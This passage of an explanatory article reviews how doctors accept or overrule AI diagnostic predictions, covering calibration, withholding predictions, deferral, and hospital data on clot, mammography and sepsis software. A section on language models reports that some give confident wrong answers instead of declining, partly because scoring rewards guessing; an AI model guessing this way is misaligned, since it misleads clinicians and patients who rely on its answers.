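| Jabbour and colleagues | Find the cause of acute respiratory failure | 73.0% | Three standard and three deliberately biased predictions per clinician | Biased prediction alone: −11.3 points. With heat map: −9.0 points |
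| Xu and colleagues, physicians | Name a skin disease from a photograph | 11.5% | About 79% | No significant change in accuracy with any format |
| Xu and colleagues, public | Tell melanoma from a harmless mole | 69.7% | 83.3% | Prediction alone: −14.6 points. Heat map: −15.3. Similar photographs: −17.0. Written reasons: −21.1 |
| Spitzer and colleagues | Diagnose from a short history and a CT or MRI image | Roughly 60% to 68% | Plain answer: 75%. Ranked list: 65%. Step by step: 80% | Followed the wrong diagnosis. Plain answer: 25% to 31%. Ranked list: 63% to 80%. Step by step: 30% |
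| Kayser and colleagues | Judge whether one suggested finding is on a chest X-ray | Not measured | 70% | Text alone: 6.2 points less accurate than a heat map, and 7.3 less than text with a heat map |

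## Can warnings and working routines help doctors reject the right predictions?

Even with an explanation, the doctor has to work out whether a prediction is wrong. Developers can also build a system that warns when its prediction is likely to be wrong, or that gives no prediction at all. Hospitals can decide whether the doctor or the model gives a diagnosis first, and who settles a disagreement. A warning helps only if it appears for the patients the model gets wrong, and models sometimes give those patients' predictions their highest confidence scores.

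### What a confidence score is worth

The simplest warning is a low confidence score. To check whether a model's scores mean what they appear to mean, a hospital can compare them with what past patients turned out to have. Here is an invented example with 1,000 patients:

| Model's stated chance of disease | Patients | Had the disease |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 600 | 60 (10%) |
| 50% | 300 | 120 (40%) |
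| 90% | 100 | 70 (70%) |

The model is well calibrated at 10% and overconfident at 90%. Researchers often summarise calibration by averaging the gaps, weighted by the number of patients, which here gives (600 × 0 + 300 × 10 + 100 × 20) ÷ 1,000 = 5 percentage points. This small average hides a gap of 20 points at the scores doctors are most likely to act on.

Developers can correct this by relabelling the scores, so that the software displays 70% wherever the model produces 90%. The order of the patients stays the same. But the correction holds only for patients like those in the check. Suppose a score of 50% is accurate in a hospital where 10% of tested patients have the disease. In a practice where 1% have it, a patient with the same score should have about an 8% chance of having the disease, even if it looks identical on the scan. A hospital therefore has to repeat the check on its own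 patients.

### Confident about the wrong patient

A model can be well calibrated for a group of patients and still be wrong about the unusual ones. In the earlier example, half of the 180 flagged patients had the disease, so a model that gave each of them a 50% chance would be perfectly calibrated for the group. But only 12.5% of the patients with an old surgical scar were ill, so the model would greatly overestimate their risk. It would underestimate the risk for the other patients, and the errors would cancel out across the group.

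A model can also be more confident about an unusual patient than about a typical one. Many models, like the readable pneumonia model, add up evidence into a total and convert it into a probability. Suppose a model has learned to treat dense, irregular tissue as evidence of a tumour. A typical tumour might score 2, which converts to an 88% probability of a tumour. An old scar that is denser and more irregular than any tumour in the training data might score 4, which converts to 98%. The calculation ignores how few such patients were in the training data. Matthias Hein and colleagues proved in 2019 that a common type of neural network gives high-confidence predictions for almost any input far enough from its training data.

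Even a perfect measure of the model's uncertainty can't alert a doctor to a fact the model never received, such as the patient's operation last week. The doctor can find that fact only in the patient's notes.

### When to give no answer

C. K. Chow's paper of 1970 is the usual reference for deciding when a classifier should withhold its answer. If a correct answer costs nothing, the rule is:

withhold if the chance of being wrong > cost of withholding ÷ cost of a wrong answer

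If a wrong answer is 10 times as bad as passing the case to a doctor without a prediction, the system should withhold any answer with more than a 10% chance of being wrong.

A missed disease and a false alarm seldom do equal harm. Suppose a missed disease does 10 units of harm, a false alarm does 1 and withholding a prediction does 0.5. For a patient whose chance of disease is p, the expected harm is 10p from an all-clear and 1 − p from a flag. The all-clear is the least harmful option below 5%, and the flag is the least harmful above 50%. Between the two, the system should withhold its prediction. This range looks much like Pauker and Kassirer's range of probabilities in which a doctor should order a test, because in both the expected harm of a mistake is greater than the harm of finding out more.

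The rule gives the lowest expected cost only if the probabilities are right. The patient whose scar scored 98% gets a flag because the model's estimate leaves hardly any doubt to act on.

### A list with a guaranteed error rate

Another approach, called conformal prediction, replaces the single diagnosis with a set of diagnoses that includes the true one at least, say, 90% of the time. It works with any model that gives each disease a probability:

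1. Take 99 past patients whose diagnoses are known and who played no part in training the model.
2. For each, note the probability the model gave to the true diagnosis.
3. Sort these from highest to lowest and take the 90th as the cut-off. Suppose it is 15%.
4. For a new patient, list every disease to which the model gives at least 15%.

The guarantee holds if the new patient comes from the same population as the 99, because the probability the model gives to that patient's true diagnosis is then equally likely to land in any of 100 places in the sorted list. In 90 of those places, it is at or above the cut-off, so the set includes the true diagnosis.

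A longer list is a warning that the model is less certain. If the model gives pneumonia a probability of 92%, the list contains only pneumonia. If it gives pneumonia 45%, heart failure 35%, a lung clot 12% and chronic lung disease 8%, the list contains the first two, and the doctor knows that the model can't separate them. But the list leaves out the clot, and a doctor who treats the list as complete may not look for it. The radiologists in Spitzer's study had the same problem with GPT-4's ranked lists.

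The 90% is also an average, so the guarantee would still hold if the sets included the true diagnosis for 95% of 900 ordinary patients and only 45% of 100 unusual ones (855 + 45 = 900 out of 1,000). A hospital with enough past cases can calculate separate cut-offs for groups it knows matter, such as children or people who have had surgery, but it can't do this for a subgroup nobody has identified.

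### Detecting unfamiliar patients

Software can also check whether a patient resembles those in the training data. One method uses the same lists of numbers as the search for similar past images, and measures how far the new image's list is from the nearest ones in the training set. The program warns the doctor if that distance is greater than it was for 99% of ordinary images. The warnings take little of the doctor's time, since they appear for only about 10 of every 1,000 ordinary patients.

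Such a check should catch a photograph of a cat, and may catch a child's X-ray sent to a model for adults, but it can miss even obvious differences. In 2018 Eric Nalisnick and colleagues trained models on photographs of everyday objects, such as animals and vehicles, to estimate how typical an image was of that collection. The models rated photographs of house numbers as more typical than photographs of the objects. A small scar on an otherwise normal mammogram is a much subtler difference. The check also can't use facts outside the image.

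### Deferring to the doctor

Chow's rule gives every withheld case the same penalty, as if doctors were equally good at all of them. Later systems use past cases to identify where doctors do better than the model. In 2023, Krishnamurthy Dvijotham and colleagues described one that compared a model's scores with doctors' recorded readings and the true diagnoses. If doctors had made fewer mistakes than the model among patients with scores between, say, 0.3 and 0.6, the system sent new patients in that range to a doctor and relied on the model for the rest.

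On past British mammograms, the system would have produced 25% fewer false alarms than the usual arrangement, in which two people read each mammogram and a third opinion settles disagreements. It would have missed no more cancers and cut clinicians' reading work by 66%. The doctors in these records made their decisions without a system telling them that it was passing them a difficult case, so the figures assume that being told would not have changed those decisions.

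### Language models that guess

A general language model can answer "I don't know", but many rarely do. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this with factual questions from six fields, including health. It takes the questions a model failed to answer correctly and calculates the "hallucination rate", the share on which the model gave a wrong answer instead of a partial answer or none.

The rate varies widely between models. In autumn 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) listed 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. On the previous version of the test, Artificial Analysis (2026) had measured 51% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The October revision removed questions that had become too easy, so the two sets of figures are not strictly comparable.

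A model that answers many questions correctly can still guess often when it doesn't know the answer. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported in November 2025 that the most accurate model then tested had a hallucination rate of 88%, meaning that when it failed to answer correctly, it usually gave a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. One cause is the way developers score models. Artificial Analysis (2025) points out that if a wrong answer scores no lower than a blank, a model can raise its score by guessing.

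The lower this rate, the more a doctor can rely on a model's confident answers. Suppose two models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly and either answer wrongly or decline on the other 40. A model with a rate of 51% gives about 20 wrong answers, so a quarter of the 80 answers it offers are wrong. A model with a rate of 4% gives about 2 wrong answers, or 3% of the 62 it offers. The questions test factual recall, however, and a model that declines to give a drug dose it can't recall may still confidently misread a shadow on a scan. Sánchez adds that fluent text might worsen automation bias by sounding more certain than the evidence justifies. This is plausible, but none of the studies in that review tested it directly.

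### What clinicians did when the prediction disappeared

Withholding a bad prediction should return doctors to the accuracy they have without AI. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction*. They gave 259 clinicians in nine American states nine real cases each of acute respiratory failure, the same condition as in their 2023 trial of heat maps. For each patient, the clinicians judged whether pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease were each present, then chose treatments.

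Clinicians assessed the first three cases without AI. For the other six, a model gave each disease a score from 0 to 100. Across all 45 patients, the model made 135 predictions and was right on 75% of them. The researchers picked out 28 predictions, from 23 of the patients, on which the model was right only about 10% of the time. One group of clinicians saw these predictions along with the rest. The other group saw the message "the model defers to you" in their place, and had to pass a short test showing they understood that it meant neither yes nor no.

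These are the results for the 28 diagnoses:

| | No AI | Wrong predictions shown | Wrong predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses | 66% | 56% | 64% |
| Correct treatment decisions | 64% | 53% | 58% |
| Missed the disease when present | 39% | 44% | 46% |
| Diagnosed the disease when absent | 27% | 43% | 21% |

Withholding the model's prediction recovered 8 of the 10 points of accuracy that clinicians lost to wrong predictions. Nurse practitioners and physician assistants recovered 15 of the 21 points they had lost. But clinicians missed more diagnoses and treatments when the model withheld its prediction than when they had no AI. Missed diagnoses rose by 18%, from 39 to 46 per 100 patients with the disease, and missed treatments rose by 35%. The rise in missed diagnoses could be due to chance, but the rise in missed treatments was statistically significant.

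The change matters when a missed disease is worse than a false alarm. For 100 patients with a disease and 100 without it, the table implies 66 errors with no AI, 87 with wrong predictions shown and 67 with those predictions withheld. If each missed disease does 10 times the harm of a false alarm, the weighted totals are 417, 483 and 481. Withholding wrong predictions was then about as harmful as showing them, and both were worse than having no AI.

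Clinicians may have read a withheld prediction as a "no", despite the test they had passed. Jabbour and colleagues also suggest that the diseases with a visible score came to mind more easily. For example, a doctor who sees a high score for heart failure and no score for pneumonia can readily explain breathlessness as heart failure. The clinicians also rated cases as slightly harder when the model withheld a prediction. In an earlier experiment by Bondi and colleagues, people looked for animals in wildlife photographs and saw either the AI's whole answer or nothing. Withholding the answer reduced the harm from wrong answers, and it left no other predictions on the screen to draw people's attention.

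Hospitals could copy that arrangement by withholding all three scores whenever one is unreliable. In this study, that would have removed the 28 mostly wrong predictions along with 41 mostly right ones for the same patients. Good predictions raised clinicians' accuracy from 80% to about 85%. If withholding a wrong prediction raises accuracy by 8 points and withholding a right one lowers it by 5, at least 38% of withheld predictions must be wrong for accuracy to improve. Here 41% would have been wrong, so accuracy would have barely improved.

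The researchers knew the correct diagnoses and chose by hand which predictions to withhold. A real system would have to rely on one of the methods above, and would still show some wrong predictions. If it caught only half of them, accuracy on those diagnoses would be about 60% instead of 64%. It would probably miss the errors made with high confidence, which doctors are also least likely to question.

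Withholding predictions hardly slowed participants down. The median time to complete the survey was 20 minutes in the group with withheld predictions and 19 minutes in the other group.

### Accuracy reminders and traffic lights

A system can display a doubtful prediction with a warning. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested this approach with 72 physicians trained in using AI. Each physician had six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had put serious errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. Half of the physicians saw only the recommendations. The others first learned how accurate ChatGPT had been on a standard test, and then saw a numerical rating and a red, amber or green light for each case. Three language models from different developers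 had rated each recommendation, and the display showed their average rating.

The physicians with the reminders scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (plausible range 1.4 to 13.9). If all of the benefit came from the three flawed cases, the gain on those cases was about 15 points. That is encouraging, because physicians in the trial that NEJM Clinician describes were still misled by planted errors after a 20-hour course on AI. But the reminder trial tested the two reminders together, so all of the benefit may have come from the light alone or from the general accuracy figure alone.

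The lights may also work less well in a clinic. The researchers planted the errors, so the three rating models had no particular reason to share them. When ChatGPT makes a mistake of its own, models that learned from much the same text may make it too and give the recommendation a green light. That could be worse than no light, because the doctor would think the diagnosis had already been checked. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) addresses cases where medical language models agree on a wrong answer, and proposes that they withhold it.

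Reading a coloured light takes a second or two. Amber and red cases take longer because the doctor has to work through the diagnosis again, but a hospital can control how much time this adds by choosing how many cases get a warning.

### Who answers first

Hospitals can also ask doctors to commit to a diagnosis before seeing the model's, which gives them something to compare it with and requires no change to the software. Xu and colleagues recommended this after their dermatology trial, although final accuracy in that trial did not depend on the order.

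Lopez and colleagues found that the order can also affect a language model. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) gave 70 American physicians up to six written cases in an hour, along with a version of GPT-4 instructed to work as a colleague. In one group, physicians pasted in the case and read the model's diagnoses before answering. In the other, they answered first, using ordinary references, and then pasted in the case and their answer. In both groups, the model could then set out where it and the physician agreed and disagreed, and criticise each diagnosis.

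The researchers had told the model to make its own assessment regardless of what the physician had written. They then examined 58 cases, 29 in which the model answered second and 29 in which it answered first. All three of the physician's initial diagnoses appeared in the model's list in 48% of cases when it answered second, compared with 3% when it answered first. For recommended next steps, the figures were 52% and 24%.

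So the routine that keeps the doctor's judgment independent can make the model's answer depend on the doctor's. Both can stay independent if the doctor writes the diagnosis down where the model can't read it, sends the model only the facts of the case, and compares the answers afterwards.

Physicians averaged 75% with ordinary references alone, 82% when they answered before seeing GPT-4's answer, and 85% when they saw its answer first. The difference between the two orders could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, physicians who saw the model's answer first scored 8.9 points higher than those who answered first. This isn't evidence that seeing the AI's answer first is safer, because GPT-4 averaged 87% by itself on these cases, so relying on it usually helped. The trial also planted no errors to test what happened when the model was wrong. Among physicians who answered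 first, the score for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they saw the model's answer and fell in 12.

An earlier trial used the same cases with ordinary GPT-4 and found almost no benefit to physicians. Everett and colleagues credit the structured comparison for the improvement. They also note that only 8% of their participants were new to such tools, compared with 32% in the earlier trial, which may explain part of the improvement. Physicians' exchanges with the model exposed at least one error. Its output described a patient as having a fever, although the recorded temperature was 99.6°F (37.6°C). A physician pointed out that the case didn't mention a fever, and the model corrected its output.

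Answering first took slightly longer, averaging 688 seconds per case compared with 631. Excluding the six physicians who hadn't followed the instructions, the gap was 92 seconds. Over 20 difficult patients, answering first would add 19 to 31 minutes, which is a lot in a busy clinic. The added time would be small if doctors did this only for the few cases where a wrong diagnosis would be dangerous.

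Committing to an answer first also doesn't guarantee a careful second look. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists rated mammograms and then reassessed them with AI. They gave two reasons about equally often for changing a rating: the AI helped them see something they had overlooked, or they trusted it more than themselves. When they changed only their confidence, they became surer mainly because they trusted the AI, without seeing anything new in the image.

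### Checking against confirmed cases

A doctor who doubts a prediction can compare the patient with confirmed cases of the disease. Solomon, Jalilian and colleagues (2024), in *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology*, built this comparison into the AI's display. When the AI named a disease, the screen also showed four chest X-rays in which physicians had confirmed it. The program didn't choose them for resembling the patient's X-ray, so the doctor had to judge whether they matched. Sixty-nine physicians, including 25 radiologists, each diagnosed 12 X-rays, which the researchers chose so that the AI was right on two thirds of them.

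| | Physicians' accuracy when the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 45% | 24% |
| AI's diagnosis | 64% | 27% |
| With heat map | 65% | 25% |
| With four confirmed cases | 69% | 27% |

The confirmed cases may have helped physicians accept correct diagnoses, though a 5-point gain could be chance in a study of this size. They did not help physicians reject wrong ones. Physicians scored only 24% without AI on the X-rays it misdiagnosed, so these images were already hard, and a wrong prediction could not lower accuracy much.

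The choice of comparison cases may be the problem, because all four supported the AI's diagnosis, as did the similar photographs in Xu's trial. A fairer check would show two confirmed cases of the AI's diagnosis beside two of the closest alternative diagnosis. The physicians would then have to look for the feature that distinguishes the two diseases, which would take longer than glancing at four pictures of the same one.

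### A third reader for disagreements

When a doctor and a model disagree, Amoei and colleagues propose that the hospital consult someone else. In their hypothetical audit of 1,000 cases, the clinician and the model were both right in 845, and exactly one was right in 140.

If a third reader settles those 140 disagreements correctly 75% of the time, the total rises to 950, compared with 925 for always following the model. A third reader who is right half the time brings it to 915, which is worse than the model alone. To beat the model, the third reader has to be right in more than 57% of the disagreements (80 of 140). That is hard, because either a clinician or a good model has already got each of these cases wrong. In Alur's study, the radiologists who disagreed with all eight models were right about half the time or less.

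The third reader should give an opinion before seeing the clinician's and the model's, because someone who knows which answer came from the model may side with the colleague or the model by default. The third reader can't catch mistakes that the clinician and model share, because only cases where they disagree are referred.

The time a third reader needs depends on the task. Kayser's participants spent 36 seconds on a chest X-ray, and at that pace 140 extra readings would take 84 minutes. Everett's physicians needed ten and a half minutes for a written case when the model answered first, so 140 of those would take almost 25 hours. A hospital could limit the third reader to disagreements in which a mistake would be serious, such as when a doctor wants to dismiss a flag for cancer.

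### Losing practice

All of these routines depend on someone who can still make the diagnosis without help. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues found signs in 2025 that this ability can fade. They compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres before and after the centres started using AI to spot growths. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months after.

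That would be 60 fewer patients with a detected growth in every 1,000, and all the doctors were experienced. But the study was observational, so the patients examined without AI may have differed between the two periods, and the doctors may have been busier or more tired in the second. It also covered only one procedure, in which the doctor looks for something on video, and the result may not apply to diagnoses based on a patient's history and blood tests.

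If the loss is real, it makes overriding riskier. By the earlier break-even formula, a doctor who catches 60% of a 90% accurate model's errors can reject up to 6.7% of its correct predictions and still break even. If the doctor catches only 40% of the errors, that limit falls to 4.4%.

Doctors can keep in practice by working some sessions with the software switched off, but the patients in those sessions lose whatever benefit it brings. If doctors instead enter their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's, they get practice on every patient and can still use the model's help. This took Everett's physicians about an extra minute per case. Whether it is enough to preserve the skill is unknown, and a doctor in a hurry can skip the practice by typing any diagnosis to make the model's appear.

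## What happens when doctors overrule AI in hospitals?

Hospital records show how doctors respond to an AI's predictions over months and years, with real patients and no deliberately planted errors. But they usually show less clearly than experiments whether the doctor or the AI was right, because the hospital has no set of correct answers to check against.

### Blood clots in the lungs

Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues studied clot-detecting software at eight sites of an American hospital system. Their records cover 117,063 scans of 84,640 patients between 2012 and 2024, with reports signed by 389 radiologists. The sites introduced the FDA-cleared software at different times between August 2019 and July 2022. When the software detects a clot, it moves the scan to the top of the radiologist's queue and shows an orange alert with the key image and a heat map. When it detects none, it shows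 a grey mark and leaves the scan where it was in the queue.

For 53,880 scans, the records include both the software's prediction and the radiologist's diagnosis. The published percentages imply roughly these totals:

| | Radiologist diagnosed a clot | Radiologist found no clot |
|---|---|---|
| Software flagged a clot | 4,810 | 940 |
| Software found no clot | 850 | 47,290 |

The average radiologist agreed with 84% of the software's flags and 97% of its negative predictions. Some gap would appear even if radiologists were equally sceptical of both, because only about a tenth of the scans show a clot, which makes a flag more likely to be wrong than a negative prediction. The gap alone therefore doesn't establish that radiologists accept negative predictions more readily, which is how Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues interpret it. The radiologists overruled about as many negative predictions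 as flags.

The 84% also doesn't show how often the software changed a diagnosis. For the typical radiologist, more than 99% of alerts arrived after they had already opened the scan, so they may have seen the clot for themselves. Radiologists diagnosed clots on 10.11% of scans before the software arrived and 10.25% afterwards.

### Why rejections fell from 30% to 12%

In the first year, radiologists rejected 30% of the software's flags. By the second year they rejected 12%, and the rate then roughly levelled off. Throughout, they diagnosed a clot in 2% to 3% of the cases where the software had found none.

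The radiologists may have learned from their patients' outcomes which flags to trust, or they may have started to check the flags less carefully, which would be automation bias. The rejection rate can't distinguish the two. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 85 of every 100 flags are right, and that in the first year radiologists reject all 15 wrong ones along with 15 right ones. A year later they reject only 12:

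| | Wrong flags rejected | Right flags rejected | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 15 | 15 | 85 of 100 |
| Second year, after learning | 12 | 0 | 97 of 100 |
| Second year, with less checking | 6 | 6 | 85 of 100 |

With less checking, the total stays at 85, but nine patients without a clot now get blood thinners and nine fewer patients with a clot go untreated.

Other changes may have contributed. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that hospitals may encourage radiologists to agree with the software, and the developer improved its display during these years. Four of the eight sites also introduced the software after the first year, so the later averages across sites include radiologists who were not in the first year's average.

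### Radiologists who rejected half the flags

In the fifth year, the typical radiologist rejected almost no flags, while those who disagreed most rejected about half. Some of this spread is due to chance. The half with the fewest scans read only 1,920 between them, which at the usual flagging rate means two or three flags each over the whole period. A radiologist who sees two flags and rejects one has a rejection rate of 50%.

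Female radiologists rejected 11.6% of flags and male radiologists 18.0%, while years of experience made no clear difference. The software also recorded how often radiologists moved the cursor over its highlighted image before signing the report. The quarter who did this most often and the quarter who did it least often each rejected 19% of flags, while the quarter just below the top rejected only 9%. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that those who checked the image most found reasons to reject flags by examining them, while those who checked it least relied on their own reading. If so, two radiologists with the same rejection rate could be working in opposite ways, and a hospital that monitored only the rates would not notice.

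### Who was right about the clots?

The only diagnosis in these records is the radiologist's own report, so it can't be used to check whether the radiologist was right. Second scans offer some independent evidence, but only 1,375 (3.8%) of the 35,896 patients whose first scan was analyzed by the software had another within 30 days.

The published figures imply that 26 of those 1,375 were patients whose flag a radiologist had dismissed. On the second scan, the radiologist and the software both found no clot in 17 of them and both found one in 8. Those eight clots may have been present at the first scan or may have formed later. Doctors are also more likely to rescan patients who aren't getting better, so these results don't show that 8 in 26 of all dismissed flags were real clots.

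In another 48 patients, a radiologist had diagnosed a clot when the software detected none. On the second scan, both the radiologist and the software found no clot in 26 of them. This doesn't prove that the overrides were wrong, because doctors normally treat a diagnosed clot with blood thinners, and it may have dissolved by the second scan.

The mortality data are also inconclusive. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues describe mortality as roughly unchanged after the software was introduced, but their unadjusted figures show deaths within 30 days rising from 4.34% to 5.13% of patients, more than chance would explain. Deaths within a year barely changed (11.71% and 11.84%). The software may not have caused the 30-day increase, because the later period includes the COVID-19 pandemic and the share of scans ordered in emergency departments rose from 56% to 75%.

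Even a well-adjusted comparison would measure the effect of introducing the software, not the effect of overriding it. Suppose a third of the 940 dismissed flags were real clots, and a fifth of those patients died for lack of treatment, as the older death rates suggest. That would mean about 63 deaths among the 42,028 patients in the later period, raising the death rate by 0.15 percentage points. A difference that small would be indistinguishable from ordinary variation.

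### Breast cancers that appeared later

Breast screening gives better evidence because women return for regular screening. If readers dismiss an AI flag and the woman has cancer, it may be found at her next screening or between rounds, as an interval cancer.

*Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) used this follow-up to count dismissed flags. The researchers took mammograms from 45,602 women at two London screening centres, where a further review, called arbitration, settles disagreements between the two readers. They replaced the second reader's assessment with the output of a Google model. Twenty-two readers, working in pairs, then arbitrated as they would in the clinic. The mammograms were years old, so the researchers knew who had developed cancer over the following 39 months, and the new decisions affected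 nobody's care.

The arbitrators dismissed 2,307 of the model's 3,124 false alarms. They also dismissed its flags for 93 women who had cancer or went on to be diagnosed with it. That is about 26 dismissed flags for each cancer missed. The original screening had found 13 of the 93 cancers, 28 were interval cancers (diagnosed between screenings), and 52 were found at the next screening, normally three years later.

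In some of those 93 cases the model was right only by luck. It had marked only the wrong place for 36 of the 84 women whose cancer location was known. An arbitrator who looked there and saw nothing suspicious had read the image correctly. If only the 48 flags that marked a real cancer count, the arbitrators dismissed about 50 flags for each cancer they missed.

Dismissing the flags spared many healthy women a recall for more tests, but it also removed most of the model's advantage in finding cancer early. Before arbitration, either the first reader or the model had picked out 32% of the interval cancers and 34% of those found at the next screening. After arbitration, those shares fell to 9% and 8%, compared with about 6% of each when both readers were human.

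Recalling all 2,400 women would have been better only if missing a cancer does more than about 25 times as much harm as a needless recall (2,307 ÷ 93). The true threshold is higher, because further tests might have missed cancers that were still very small or that the model had marked in the wrong place.

Three quarters of the 93 women had earlier mammograms, which the readers could see but the model did not use. For about two thirds of those women, readers reported that the earlier images had affected their decision. These images may have misled some readers, because a slow-growing cancer can look much the same as it did three years before.

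### Dismissed flags in live screening

Three studies recorded what happened when AI flagged women during real screening. de Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, studied a service in Aberdeen, Scotland. Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026), in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, studied one in Germany. A Swedish trial called ScreenTrustCAD published its counts in 2025, and they appear in Diagnostic Imaging's *AI-Initiated Recalls After Screening Mammography Demonstrate Higher PPV for Breast Cancer*. These are the results for women whom AI flagged and the two human readers did not, though the Aberdeen figures include some women whom arbitrators had already reviewed and cleared (the German figures come from subtracting one published total from another):

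| | Flagged by AI | Recalled | Cancers found | Flags dismissed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aberdeen | 1,345 | 55 | 11 | 1,290 |
| Sweden | 1,886 | 86 | 19 | 1,800 |
| Germany | 861 | 149 | 10 | 712 |

The reviewers overruled AI for the great majority of these women, but still found 40 cancers that the usual human reading had missed. None of the three studies has reported how many of the 3,802 women whose AI results were overruled later developed cancer. Lehnen and colleagues counted a woman as free of cancer if the reviewers recommended no further tests, so every decision to overrule AI was correct by definition.

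The Aberdeen reviewers gave reasons for dismissing flags. In 54% of dismissals, they saw no notable change from earlier mammograms. Another 30% involved features that looked harmless, 7% calcium in blood vessels, and 2.6% scars or other effects of surgery. The reviewers spent no more than half a minute on 63% of the reviews. De Vries and colleagues plan to monitor interval cancers among these women, which should show whether such quick dismissals were safe.

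The Swedish radiologists seem to have trusted AI's flags less than each other's. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reports that women flagged by just one radiologist were recalled 14.2% of the time, compared with 4.6% for those flagged only by AI. Yet 22% of the women recalled because of AI had cancer, compared with 3.4% of those recalled because of one radiologist. The researchers warn that distrust of AI may lead radiologists to recall too few of the women it flags. They also point out that AI may pick up signs that are harder for a radiologist to see, which could also explain the lower recall rate.

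Readers recalled the women whose results looked most suspicious, so cancer may have been far rarer among the women whose flags they dismissed. The 22% therefore doesn't show that many of the 1,800 dismissed flags were cancers. Only follow-up of the women who weren't recalled can show how many had cancer.

The same problem arises with flags from human readers. In Norway, women had higher odds of a later cancer if a panel had dismissed a reader's flag than if both readers had cleared them, according to *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations*. A fair test of how readers handle AI flags would compare the number of cancers missed per dismissed AI flag with the number missed per dismissed flag from a colleague.

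A cancer diagnosed after a negative screening doesn't always mean someone made a mistake. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, radiologists reviewed the screening images of 46 such interval cancers and judged that 8 had been clearly missed, 19 had not been visible at all, and the rest fell in between. AI had marked the correct site in 16 of the 46 and a wrong one in 11.

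### A trial of AI and radiologists together

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the full results of a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with or without AI. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram to determine whether one or two radiologists should read it, and marked suspicious areas for them. In the other group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI.

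| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The difference in interval cancers could be due to chance, but the trial showed what it was designed to show, that AI was not substantially worse. The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant. An earlier analysis found that AI cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%, according to ecancer's *AI supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*.

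This is much stronger evidence than a before-and-after comparison, because women were randomly assigned to be screened with or without AI. It shows that radiologists who were free to overrule the software found more of the cancers without raising more false alarms. It doesn't show whether their overrides helped, because they may have corrected many of the software's errors or dismissed flags that would have improved the result further.

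### Sepsis alerts that nobody acted on

Hospitals also record how clinicians respond to sepsis alerts, and the outcome of sepsis is known within days. The review *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* describes a study by Adams and colleagues of TREWS, a sepsis alert system, across more than 590,000 patient encounters. The in-hospital death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on an alert within three hours than when they left it unaddressed.

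Ignoring the alerts may have caused some of those extra deaths, but the comparison can't prove it. Clinicians may respond fastest when a patient has obvious signs of sepsis, and patients with vaguer symptoms may be harder to treat whatever the software does. An unaddressed alert isn't necessarily an override, either. The clinician may have examined the patient and ruled out sepsis, or never seen the alert.

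In *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, emergency department nurses received the model's alerts and decided which to pass on to physicians. They passed on about 55%, and the patients with those alerts were more likely to get antibiotics in time. The study at least separates alerts the nurses judged from alerts that nobody read, but the nurses may well have passed on the clearest cases.

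The model's accuracy also matters. According to the same review, independent testing of the Epic Sepsis Model, another widely used system, found a sensitivity of 33% and a positive predictive value of 12%. A clinician who dismissed all of its alerts would be right 88% of the time, but the other 12% of alerts would be for patients with sepsis.

### What would show that an override was right?

A hospital would need to record the doctor's own diagnosis before the prediction appears, then the prediction, the final decision and the reason for any override. For images, it would also need to record the exact place the software marked. Without those locations, nobody could have known that the London model marked the wrong place in 36 of the missed cancers.

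It would then need a diagnosis that depends on neither the doctor nor the software. For lung clots, a panel of specialists could re-read the original scans without knowing what either had concluded. Using the original scans avoids the problem of clots that dissolve or form later. The American records contain about 1,790 disagreements, a manageable number to re-read. The panel should also re-read a sample of the scans on which radiologist and software agreed, since both can be wrong.

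For breast screening, the hospital has to follow every woman whose AI flag was dismissed at least until her next screening, and have experts check whether any later cancer was visible at the spot the software marked. The Swedish trial's team has started part of this work. Its lead researcher, Kristina Lång, told AuntMinnie for *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* that they are reviewing the interval cancers to see which were visible in retrospect. They are also running the same software on the mammograms of women screened without AI to identify those it would have flagged.

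Follow-up still can't show whether a recall would have found the cancer sooner. To find out, a screening service could randomly choose some of the women whose flags its readers want to dismiss and offer them further tests anyway. If about 4% of them had a cancer, as in London, a group of 500 would include roughly 20 women with cancer and 480 who were tested needlessly.

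## Who is held responsible for a wrong acceptance or rejection?

A hospital may never find out whether a doctor was right to dismiss an AI's flag. If the patient is harmed and sues, a court must still decide whether the doctor acted as a reasonably careful doctor would have, a standard the doctor can meet even if dismissing the flag was a mistake.

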